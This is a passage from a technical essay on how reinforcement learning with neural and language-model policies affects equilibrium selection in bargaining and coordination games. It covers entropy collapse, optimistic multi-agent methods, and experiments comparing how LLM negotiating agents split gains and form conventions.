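In that setting, redrawn valuations would add noise even if no agent explored. In the earlier example with prices of 1 and 9, the seller values the item at 0 and the buyer values it at 4 or 15. At the wasteful high price, the seller earns 9 from the high buyer and nothing from the low one, so its estimate for asking 9 averages 4.5, compared with an average of 3 if it asked 1 instead. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0, four low buyers in a row are enough to make the seller prefer asking 1. At the efficient low price, the seller always earns 1. Redrawn valuations therefore disturb only the wasteful equilibrium here, although the high buyer would also have to lower its bid before the agents could settle on the low price.

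The same noise can disrupt the efficient two-price equilibrium, where the seller at 0 averages 4 by asking 3 and would average 3.5 by asking 7. With the same learning rate, seven low buyers in a row make asking 7 look better, so the seller stops trading with the low buyer. At α = 0.01, it would take 69.

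## Which assumptions fail for large neural policies

Tabular Q-learners keep a separate estimate for every type and offer. This becomes impractical when an agent has many possible valuations, remembers a long history or negotiates in sentences, so designers use a neural network instead. Its weights, which can number in the billions, determine the probability of every action in every situation. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. A language model does this for every token (a word or part of a word), so it makes many such choices to produce a single offer.

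Many of these policies learn by policy gradient. The agent acts, compares its payoff with the average in that situation (the difference is the action's advantage), and changes its weights slightly to make actions with above-average payoffs more likely. The theorems on rare mistakes make five assumptions that don't fit this training: mistakes are independent, they have comparable probabilities, exploration never stops, agents play best replies between mistakes, and time is unlimited.

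### Independent mistakes

Resistances can be added because mistakes are independent. If each mistake has probability ε, five of them in particular rounds have probability ε⁵. The proofs also require that a change in one situation not affect the others. Jensen and colleagues keep a separate record for each type, and Zhang and colleagues apply their selection rule separately in every situation.

Offers that a fixed network samples in separate negotiations are still independent, but a change to the weights affects every later offer until another update reverses it. Suppose one unlucky update makes a stag hunter choose hare for the next 20 rounds. That update can fill the partner's whole sample with hare, although five mistakes would have been enough to leave stag. An unlucky update in the other direction can supply all 15 mistakes needed to leave hare. If the two kinds of update are equally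 rare, both conventions have a resistance of 1 and are stochastically stable.

With private valuations, one type's experience can also change another type's offers. In the earlier two-price equilibrium, the buyers bid 3 and 7, and the seller values the item at 0 or 6. Suppose the seller is still learning whether to ask 3 or 7, and its policy has only two weights, w and v. The logit of asking 7 rather than 3 is w when the seller values the item at 0 and w + v when it values the item at 6.

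The seller at 6 earns 0.5 on average by asking 7 and loses 2 by asking 3, so 7 is better by 2.5. For the seller at 0, asking 3 is better by 0.5. If both types start out equally likely to ask 3 or 7, the seller at 6 pushes w up five times as hard as the seller at 0 pushes it down. The seller at 0 therefore first learns to ask 7, against its own interest, and sells less often to the low buyer. With a tabular policy, it would have moved toward 3 from the first update. Further training can correct the shared policy once the seller at 6 almost always asks 7 and its push on w fades, but by then the buyers may have changed their bids.

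This calculation shows the mechanism in a very small policy, but its strength in a large one is an open empirical question. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives indirect evidence from a language model that both proposes and solves problems. The model's choices became predictable more slowly when the researchers stopped training it as a proposer. According to the paper, the likely reason is that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared policy.

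Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, explain that the exact effect of an update is intractable because tokens depend on one another, so they treat every logit as a separate parameter, as in a table. They cite earlier work in which this approximation closely tracked the overall change in randomness. The approximation could still mispredict which type makes which offer.

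A separate network for each type would remove the interference between types. This is feasible for two or ten types but not for a continuous range of valuations, and the types could no longer learn from each other's experience. Alternatively, a theorist could treat all the weights together as the state of one large Markov chain. Seven billion 16-bit weights give about 2 to the power 112 billion states. Young's theorem would apply if noise could move the weights between any two states, but nobody could list the conventions or compute their resistances.

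### Comparable probabilities

Counting mistakes is enough to predict the selected convention only if all mistakes are about equally unlikely. Constant-factor differences in their probabilities do not matter as ε goes to zero, but Bergin and Lipman showed that differences in the exponent of ε can make almost any outcome stable.

Softmax policies easily produce action probabilities that differ in the exponent. An action whose logit is d below the usual action's has a probability of about e⁻ᵈ, so a gap of 5 gives about 1 in 150 and a gap of 20 gives about 1 in 500 million. In a language model, pretraining on human text creates such gaps before the agent starts bargaining.

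Suppose that stag hunters choose hare by mistake with probability e⁻²⁰, and hare hunters choose stag by mistake with probability e⁻⁵. In samples of 20, it still takes 5 mistakes to leave stag and 15 to leave hare. But a given set of 5 mistakes by stag hunters now has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, while a given set of 15 by hare hunters has probability e⁻⁷⁵, so leaving stag is less likely. If the temperature then falls toward zero, both exponents grow in proportion and the hunters spend almost all their time at stag, the convention that equal mistake rates rule out. This happens whenever the exponent for stag hunters' mistakes is more than three times the exponent for hare hunters' mistakes.

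Unequal mistake rates can also change which split is selected in bargaining. In Nash's demand game with ten units and samples of 60, equal mistake rates select the even split. But sellers might demand 7 by mistake with probability ε, perhaps because the training text contains many ambitious sellers, while every other mistake has probability ε⁴. Buyers then leave the even split after 24 mistaken demands of 7, which have a joint probability of order ε²⁴. The most likely way to leave the 7–3 split takes nine mistaken demands of 4 by buyers, which have a joint probability of order ε³⁶. A comparison of all nine conventions shows that 7–3 is now stochastically stable.

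Both reversals follow from the theory, but it is only an inference that real bargaining agents have such gaps. Developers can check by reading the probabilities the model assigns to different offers. They can also restore comparable mistake rates by adding uniform exploration over a list of offers, as in epsilon-greedy learning. This is easy if the price is a separate field, but random tokens in a written message would mostly produce nonsense. Uniform exploration also doesn't guarantee a better outcome, since in the stag hunt it would restore the selection of hare.

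### Persistent exploration

The learning process can leave every convention only if each action keeps a positive probability, and policy gradient methods set no such lower limit. Researchers measure how much randomness remains by the policy's entropy,

H = −Σ_a P(a) ln P(a).

For a choice between two actions, H is 0.69 if both are equally likely, 0.06 if one has a probability of 99 per cent, and zero if the agent always takes the same action. For language models, researchers usually report the average H over all tokens.

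Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy H dropped sharply early in training in many runs that did nothing to prevent it. Performance R levelled off at the same time and followed the formula R = −a·e^H + b, where a and b are fitted constants. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, reached when H is zero. If H starts at 0.25, the model has made just over half of the possible gain when H falls to 0.125.

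Entropy falls when actions that are already likely have high advantages. Suppose a seller demands 7 in 80 per cent of negotiations and 5 in the rest. If 7 pays more and training raises its share to 90 per cent, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If 5 pays more and its share rises to 30 per cent, entropy rises to 0.61. Cui and colleagues expressed this as a covariance between an action's probability and the change in its logit, and found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Entropy also falls for agents that have settled on a split, because their usual demand is the best reply.

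Later work confirms that the collapse is common, though not inevitable:

- Xu and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion weights on mathematics problems. Its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and then approached zero.
- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of an agent trained to search for information fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.
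- *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the collapse was more severe in models that had spent longer imitating examples before reinforcement learning began.
- In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), entropy collapsed rapidly under one training objective but remained stable under another.

These measurements come from problem solving and search. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related collapse in self-play that includes a negotiation game, where match results became almost deterministic. Bargaining agents would then plausibly keep whichever convention they held when exploration faded, though this is an inference.

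Several methods slow or reverse the collapse. Cui and colleagues limit updates to the tokens with the highest covariance by clipping them or penalising large changes in their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method, the penalty kept entropy at more than ten times the baseline's plateau. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion weights and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

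Xu and colleagues instead rescale updates so that their estimated effects on entropy cancel. If some updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and others would raise it by 1, the method halves the first group and multiplies the second by 1.5. *Long-MDR* (2026) restores an earlier copy of the model when entropy keeps falling but the reward has stopped rising. It then resumes training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

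A policy can have high average entropy without exploring in the way the theorems require. For example, a seller might phrase its demand for 7 in hundreds of ways without ever demanding 5. To test whether exploration persists in bargaining, developers would have to measure the entropy of the offers themselves. Restoring an earlier copy of a policy can also return the agents to a convention they had left, a move that stochastic stability does not cover.

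### Best replies between mistakes

In adaptive play, a hunter whose sample contains enough mistakes may switch to hare at once, and best replies then complete the transition. A policy gradient agent changes its probabilities gradually and learns slowly about actions it rarely takes.

Suppose a hunter stores a single logit for choosing stag over hare, and its partner has switched to stag for good. Stag now pays 4 and hare pays 3. If the hunter chooses stag with probability p, each update changes the logit on average by

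η p(1 − p)(4 − 3),

where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, a hunter that starts at p = 0.1 reaches even odds after about 130 updates. One that starts at p = 0.001 needs about 10,000. In the reversed stag hunt, a hunter that chooses hare with probability e⁻²⁰ would need about 1.6 billion updates to reach even odds, even if its partner never hunted stag again.

The noise in these updates also depends on the current weights. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If responses either succeed or fail, and succeed with probability p, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* shows that the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g responses is

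p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

In groups of eight, this is 0.22 at p = 0.5 and 0.009 at p = 0.99. More importantly, all eight responses receive the same reward in under 1 per cent of groups at p = 0.5 but in 92 per cent at p = 0.99. These groups provide no learning signal because every advantage is zero.

Applying the variance formula, which is a mathematical result, to bargaining is an inference. If the seller always demands 7 and the buyer always demands 3, every negotiation in a group gives the same payoffs and this part of the update is zero. The noise that could move the agents to another split therefore shrinks as they approach a convention, at a rate that depends on the network.

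If valuations were redrawn for each negotiation in a group, rewards would keep varying, but much of that variation would come from which valuations were drawn rather than from the quality of the offers.

Some theory covers learners that never calculate a best reply. Perturbed learning automata raise the probability of an action in proportion to the payoff it earns, and occasionally act at random. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) cites results showing that such agents may still end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt. Dropping the best-reply assumption therefore does not necessarily change which equilibrium is selected.

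Results for policy gradients mostly concern whether agents reach an equilibrium. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that independent policy gradient learners converge in a large class of games with a potential function. They also cite Askenazi-Golan and colleagues (2026), who show that gradient-based learners converge to certain strict equilibria of repeated games if they start close enough to them. The size of the basins of attraction is an open problem, so the result does not determine which equilibrium a randomly initialised agent will reach.

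### Unlimited time

Training runs are much shorter than the waiting times in the theory. Xu and colleagues sample 256 responses per step, so 250 steps would produce 64,000 responses. In the reversed stag hunt, the expected wait to leave even the less stable convention is on the order of e⁷⁵ rounds, or about 4 × 10³², so agents would keep the convention they started with, whichever one the theory predicts.

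Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they deploy it. A frozen agent may still make unusual offers and respond to what its partner says, but failed deals will not change its policy. For such agents, the useful quantity is the probability that training ends in each convention, which depends on the initial weights, the order of the training data and the stopping time. This conclusion is based on how training works, not on an experiment comparing bargaining agents before and after deployment.

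Agents from separate training runs also cannot adjust to each other once their policies are frozen. If a seller learned to demand 7 and a buyer from another run learned to demand 5, they never reach a deal. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies mixed pairs in a cooperative cooking game. Moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as partners trained by a method that computes a Nash equilibrium at each stage. The paper warns that this method can select different equilibria at different stages and attributes its agents' advantage to risk aversion.

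Continuing to train the agents after deployment would not by itself shorten the waits. Developers have more influence over the early phase of training, when the agents still explore widely. Experiments with deep multi-agent learning show that this phase can lead agents to the worse equilibrium.

### Exploration and the safe equilibrium

Neural policies are often close to uniform at the start of training. In the earlier stag hunt, stag yields 2 on average against a uniform partner and hare yields 3. Each hunter therefore becomes more likely to choose hare, which makes stag even less attractive to the other. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) describes this feedback in a similar game, where stag initially yields 2 and hare yields 2.5.

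Machine learning researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that it occurs when the actions of a worse equilibrium earn higher rewards on average against a partner who acts arbitrarily. In a symmetric game with two actions and a partner who chooses uniformly at random, this is the condition for risk dominance. Heavy exploration at the start is enough to lead the agents to the safe equilibrium, without a long series of rare mistakes.

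A standard test is the Climbing game, in which both agents receive the payoff in the chosen cell.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, the first agent earns −6.3 on average from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so it learns to choose C. The second agent's best reply to C is B, and the first agent's best reply to B is also B. They stop there with a payoff of 7 each, because either would get −30 by trying A alone.

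In the Penalty game, the agents each receive 10 if one chooses A and the other C, 2 if both choose B, and a penalty k if both choose A or both choose C. All other combinations give 0. When k = −100, an agent whose partner chooses uniformly at random receives an average of −30 from A or C and 0.67 from B.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, tested several deep learning methods on both games. The next table gives the total payoff over 25 rounds.

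| Method | Climbing | Penalty, k from −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (a standard policy gradient method) | 175 | 50 |
| HATRPO (updates agents one after another) | 150 | 50 |
| NA-MAPPO (adds noise to advantages) | 175 | 50 |
| MAVEN (coordinates exploration) | 175 | 50 |
| OptiMAPPO (ignores negative advantages) | 275 | 250 |
| Highest possible | 275 | 250 |

Adding noise did not help in either game. All these methods reached the best outcome when there was no penalty, so the problem was the risk of failed coordination rather than the number of equilibria.

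Results for a given method can vary, however. Christianos and colleagues found that MAPPO did reach the best outcome in the Penalty game at k = −100 but failed in Climbing. The teams trained their agents separately, and the differences suggest that implementation and training settings matter as well as the game.

Agents can also learn to hunt stag together when doing so is less risky. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), a shared stag pays 5, hunting stag alone pays nothing, hunting hare alone pays 3, and a shared hare pays 2. Three algorithms reached stag in all 30 runs, while the others failed to converge consistently. This is consistent with the explanation above, because stag and hare both pay 2.5 on average against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

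### Methods that favour the better equilibrium

In Pareto Actor-Critic, the algorithm of Christianos and colleagues, an agent evaluates each of its actions by assuming that its partner will respond with whatever action gives the agent the highest payoff. A neural network called the critic estimates the payoff of every combination of actions. In the earlier stag hunt, the agent therefore values stag at 4 and hare at 3, however often its partner has hunted hare.

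Pareto Actor-Critic applies to no-conflict games, in which all agents prefer the same outcome. There are 21 structurally distinct games of this kind with two players, two actions and strictly ranked outcomes. Pareto Actor-Critic found the best equilibrium in all 21, with five training runs per game. Two standard algorithms did not consistently find it in three games that resemble the stag hunt. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium. In each of the three difficult games, at least one player expects the same payoff from either action when its partner chooses uniformly at random, so chance may have decided some runs.

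Larger tasks give stronger evidence. In one foraging game, two agents earn 1 if they collect food together and lose 0.6 if an attempt fails. Of the methods tested, only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it earned clearly more than zero. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic earned close to 1, compared with about 0.6 for the next best methods. In a game where two agents must push a boulder together, it lost points during the first half of training because it kept trying joint actions that had failed, but it finished with the highest score.

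These gains require information that separate bargaining companies would not normally share, because the critic sees the other agents' observations and actions during training. The number of action combinations also grows exponentially with the number of agents, although the variant uses an approximation that scales better.

OptiMAPPO is a simpler method that treats negative advantages as zero, so an agent does not give up on an action merely because its partner responded badly. Zhao and colleagues report that it outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Optimism worked less well with deep Q-learning, where it inflated the agents' estimates of future payoffs.

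A third approach makes agents risk-seeking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that values an uncertain payoff u at

(1/β) ln E[exp(βu)],

where E is the average over what the partner might do. A larger β gives more weight to good outcomes, and as β approaches zero the value approaches the ordinary average. At β = 1, stag is worth 3.3 against a uniform partner and hare is worth 3, so a hunter learns to choose stag.

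Risk-seeking can also change which equilibrium rare mistakes select. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, in large populations playing symmetric games, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select an equilibrium that is clearly best for everyone, while sufficiently risk-averse agents select the one with the best guaranteed payoff. In the stag hunt with samples of 20 and β = 1, leaving stag takes 13 mistakes and leaving hare takes 8, so adaptive play selects stag. With large samples, it selects stag for any β above about 0.61.

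*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) tested risk attitudes with a policy gradient method in a repeated stag hunt. Over 3,000 episodes, a risk-seeking agent learned to cooperate reliably, a risk-averse agent learned to hunt hare, and a standard agent chose stag about 63 per cent of the time. The partner's strategy was random and changed at every step, so the experiment shows how one agent responds to noise, not which equilibrium two learners reach.

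### Optimism in bargaining

Bargainers prefer different splits, which violates Pareto Actor-Critic's assumption that all agents prefer the same outcome. In the demand game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, each agent using this algorithm would assume that the other will demand 3, so both would demand 7 and get nothing. In the sealed-bid double auction with prices between 0 and 1, the buyer would assume an ask of 0 and bid 0, while the seller would assume a bid of 1 and ask 1. They would end up in the no-trade equilibrium whatever their valuations.

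Risk-seeking can be just as harmful. Suppose agents with β = 1 have settled on an even split of ten units and draw samples of 60 demands. If one demand in a seller's sample is mistakenly zero, demanding all ten units has a risk-adjusted value of 5.9, compared with 5 for the usual demand of five. The seller therefore gives up a reliable deal for a 1-in-60 chance of getting all ten units.

Redrawn valuations create another problem, because a low payoff may reflect the partner's type rather than its inexperience. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that optimism can lead to worse outcomes when random rewards are misleading. In the earlier game with prices of 1 and 9, suppose that only one buyer in 20 has the high valuation and bids 9, while the others bid 1. The seller earns an average of 0.45 by asking 9 and 1.2 by asking 1. But if it records only the highest payoff from each price, it estimates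 a payoff of 9 from asking 9 and 5 from asking 1, so it keeps asking 9 and fails to trade with 19 out of 20 buyers.

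## How language-model agents bargain and coordinate in experiments

Most bargaining experiments with language models keep the weights fixed and start each negotiation afresh, so a run of mistakes cannot move the agents from one convention to another. These experiments measure how much of the available gain the agents capture with habits learned in training, and how they divide it. A few others let the agents adapt, either by changing their weights or "in context", by having the model read a record of earlier meetings before it acts.

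### Two private reservation prices

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament similar to the opening example. Each agent knew only its own reservation price. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could exchange messages, but only a separate formal offer was binding, so a program could compute the payoffs without interpreting the text. Five models from 2025 played both roles against one another and against copies of themselves. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The table covers only the 400 listings where trade offered a gain.

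| Model | Share of gain as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

The shares are averages over completed deals. DeepSeek's deal rates follow from the overall scores in the paper, which multiply share by deal rate.

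Overall, the agents completed about 94 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but the setting made this fairly easy. For an item whose past prices run from 100 to 200, Bergemann and colleagues draw the seller's reservation price evenly from 60 to 90 and the buyer's from 40 to 210. A fixed price of 90 would suit every seller and exclude only buyers with reservation prices below 90. It would lose 11 per cent of the worthwhile trades but under 2 per cent of the gain, because the lost trades are worth so little. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit therefore rules out very little of the possible gain in this setting, and agents can do well without solving a hard selection problem.

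OpenAI's o3 had the largest shares and the highest deal rates. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round. Unlike in Nash's demand game, the seller could retreat from a high demand, and a deal in round seven was worth as much as the same deal in round one. The written instructions given to each agent (the prompt) also recommended ambitious opening offers, so the tournament doesn't show that models would discover this strategy unaided.

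In the other 200 listings, the buyer valued the item less than the seller did, so any deal meant a loss for at least one of them. When selling to o3, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. Sellers rarely made this error against the other buyers. A language model's mistake rate can thus depend on which model it bargains with, and a single exploration rate ε does not capture this dependence.

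### One private type and a computed equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, compares agents with a computed equilibrium in a negotiation where delay is costly. A seller produces units for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60 each. Expected demand is either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The best contract creates a gain of about 2,160 if demand is high and 960 if it is low, so a high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one to pay less.

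The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends Bayesian equilibrium to several rounds by having each agent update its beliefs after every offer. If the buyer moves first, its opening offer reveals its type and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, the high-demand buyer accepts at once, while the low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the bargaining in round two. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average in this equilibrium.

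Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the available gain, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. If each further round reduces the remaining value by a tenth, a deal in round three is worth 81 per cent of an immediate one. Under the experiment's discount factors, some much harsher, the agents kept 66 per cent of the gain, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this comparison as a stress test because a round between two programs takes only seconds.

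The buyers mostly revealed their types. When they opened, high-demand buyers asked for 78 units on average and low-demand buyers for 42, close to the best quantity for each. Sellers that opened proposed about 60 units, the average of the two quantities, which suited neither type. Negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99), so the sellers' opening proposals cannot be the main cause of the long negotiations, although Liang and Xu link the two.

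The weakest models also signed contracts that lost them money, despite instructions to refuse them. At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2 per cent of cases in the lowest tier, 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and none in the top tier (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). Within the lowest tier, the rate was 36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and 3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of the three that can reason at length before it answers, but it is also newer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being a newer model. Because the models have fixed weights and no memory, they can repeat such errors in every later negotiation.

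### Splits inherited from training

When each model bargained with itself, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. These splits may be conventions learned in training, since training on different texts and feedback might give models different norms for dividing the gain from a sale.

Liang and Xu do not identify the cause, but their mixed pairings help test the idea. The next table combines their figures for the top three models. The entry for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max follows from their averages.

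| Buyer's share of the gain | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max gets more from every seller than any other model does, and as a seller, it concedes more to every buyer. Its behavior in both roles is consistent with a convention that the buyer should gain more.

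In other respects, these splits are unlike conventions. Agents with incompatible habits get nothing in Nash's demand game, but all 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in a deal, so the habits are flexible starting points. The Qwen seller also does not play a best reply. It keeps 9 per cent of the gain against a Qwen buyer, while GPT-5.2 gets 41 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 39 per cent against the same buyer. A seller that could learn from its payoffs would have good reason to abandon this split.

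The buyer's share also varies widely among models from the same company, ranging from 53 to 91 per cent among Alibaba's. For GPT-5-mini, it rises from 42 to 51 per cent when the agents can exchange only numbers, so part of the split depends on the words they exchange. To find out whether training creates these habits, researchers would have to give copies of one base model different later training and let each copy bargain with itself.

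All nine models tended to divide the gain more evenly than the equilibrium does. When the seller was patient and the buyer impatient, the models gave the buyer 40 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in equilibrium. With the roles reversed, they gave the buyer 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium. This could reflect a norm of fairness in human writing, similar to the one that Hwang and colleagues suspected in their pilot sessions. It could also mean that the models respond only weakly to the discount factors in their prompts.

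### Choosing models and writing prompts

Even if no agent learns, the companies that deploy agents can change models. In the table above, a buying company does best with Qwen3-Max whichever model the seller uses. Against Qwen3-Max, a selling company does best with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose results are too close to separate. If both companies choose their best model, the buyer gets about 60 per cent rather than 91. This comparison ignores losses from delay, which would count against Qwen3-Max because it was the slowest of the three when bargaining with copies of itself.

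In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) analyse markets in which two players each choose a language model to act for them and a regulator sets the rules, such as how many rounds the agents have. They use data from 80,100 games played by 13 models, including sales in which buyer and seller have private valuations. They compute the Nash equilibria of the players' choice of models before and after another model is released.

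A new model can shift the outcome even if nobody uses it. In one bargaining example, the players earn 0.49 and 0.50 under the fairest rules. Once the new model is available, the first player would adopt it under those rules and make the outcome less fair, so the regulator switches to other rules. Neither player uses the model under the new rules, but the first now earns 0.52 and the second 0.46. Shapira and colleagues average fairness over the equilibria when a market has several, so their analysis does not show which one the players would reach. They also note that they leave out dynamic learning.

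In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt and kept the model fixed. In an international competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

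Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in each deal, while dominant agents claimed more. This need not conflict with the success of o3's aggressive pricing in the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, because warmth here means friendliness and empathy in the instructions, and an agent can be friendly while holding out for a high price. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest deal rate as a buyer because of how it handled prices and walked away, regardless of its tone.

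The agents in the competition could not learn, though the participants tested their prompts against others and revised them after a preliminary round. One round of feedback is enough to improve a prompt, but far too little to show which way of bargaining would prevail if people kept revising.

### Conventions in populations of language models

The experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) came much closer to adaptive play. Its populations usually contained 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a population. The models, from 2023 and 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter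 versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

Every model's populations settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds. Since all names earn the same payoff, the experiment tests only selection among equally good conventions. It cannot show whether language models would choose an efficient convention over a safe one.

Some names won far more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent without any memory picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third meeting, agents picked M 56.3 per cent of the time on average.

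This bias came from how the agents responded to their records. After an agent had picked M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it picked M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that record were swapped, it picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. In both cases its partners had used each letter once, so either letter was a best reply and an agent in adaptive play would choose at random. Over many meetings, this asymmetry made M more likely to become the convention.

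Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly the conventions held. Once a population had agreed on one of two names, they added committed agents that always used the other. If the committed group was large enough, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. It was larger when the established name was one the model's populations tended to choose anyway. Llama 3.1 populations switched away from the name they favoured less even when there were no committed agents.

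The thresholds would fall in a much narrower range if the agents played best replies. If each ordinary agent switched once three of its last five partners had used the new name, a committed group of about 17 per cent would convert everyone in a large population, whichever name came first. With a record of three meetings, as in the Llama 3 test, about 11 per cent would be enough. The actual thresholds therefore depend on how each model responds to its record as well as on the payoffs.

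The random mistakes counted in resistance upset a convention only when enough of them happen close together. A committed minority doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because its members deviate every time and their partners keep encountering the new name. The critical share therefore measures how much steady deviation a convention can withstand, but not how long it would last under rare, random errors.

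The two measures can still rank conventions in the same order, because both depend on how much contrary evidence an agent needs before it switches. Ashery and colleagues add that agents explore more around the weaker convention. Bergin and Lipman studied this kind of difference in mistake rates. Here the payoffs favour neither name, so differences in how agents explore and respond decide the outcome.

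Critics have argued that the results are indistinguishable from data leakage, in which the models reproduce an outcome they read about during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study how the models behave in a standard experiment, and also cites the tipping points and the bias that appears only in groups. The original paper found biased agreement even when random strings replaced the letters and when the prompts were reworded. This makes a memorised preference for particular letters an unlikely explanation, although the models may still have known that players in such games are supposed to converge.

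### Training by imitation and reinforcement

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then trained them in negotiations against GPT-4.1, using group relative policy optimisation with eight attempts at each negotiation.

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. As a seller to GPT-4.1, the 8-billion model raised its share of the gain from 33 to 61 per cent. But the models reached agreement less often in six of the eight combinations of model size, role and opponent. The deal rate fell most for the 14-billion seller against GPT-4.1, from 97 to 49 per cent. Even if that seller had taken 68 per cent of the gain in each deal, the highest share for any group of sellers after imitation, it would have earned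 about 34 per cent of all the available gain, compared with 38 per cent before. Imitation did improve both the deal rate and the share of the 8-billion buyer, which had failed to close almost half of its worthwhile deals before training.

Reinforcement learning largely reversed these effects. The 14-billion-parameter seller again closed 99 per cent of its deals with GPT-4.1, and its share returned to 40 per cent, about where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives no credit for surplus when the agent walks away, even if walking away is right, and scores accepting a loss no lower. Against o3-mini, which the models had not met in training, the 8-billion-parameter seller made deals in 6.5 per cent of the negotiations where no worthwhile trade existed, compared with 4 per cent before any training and 0.25 per cent after imitation.

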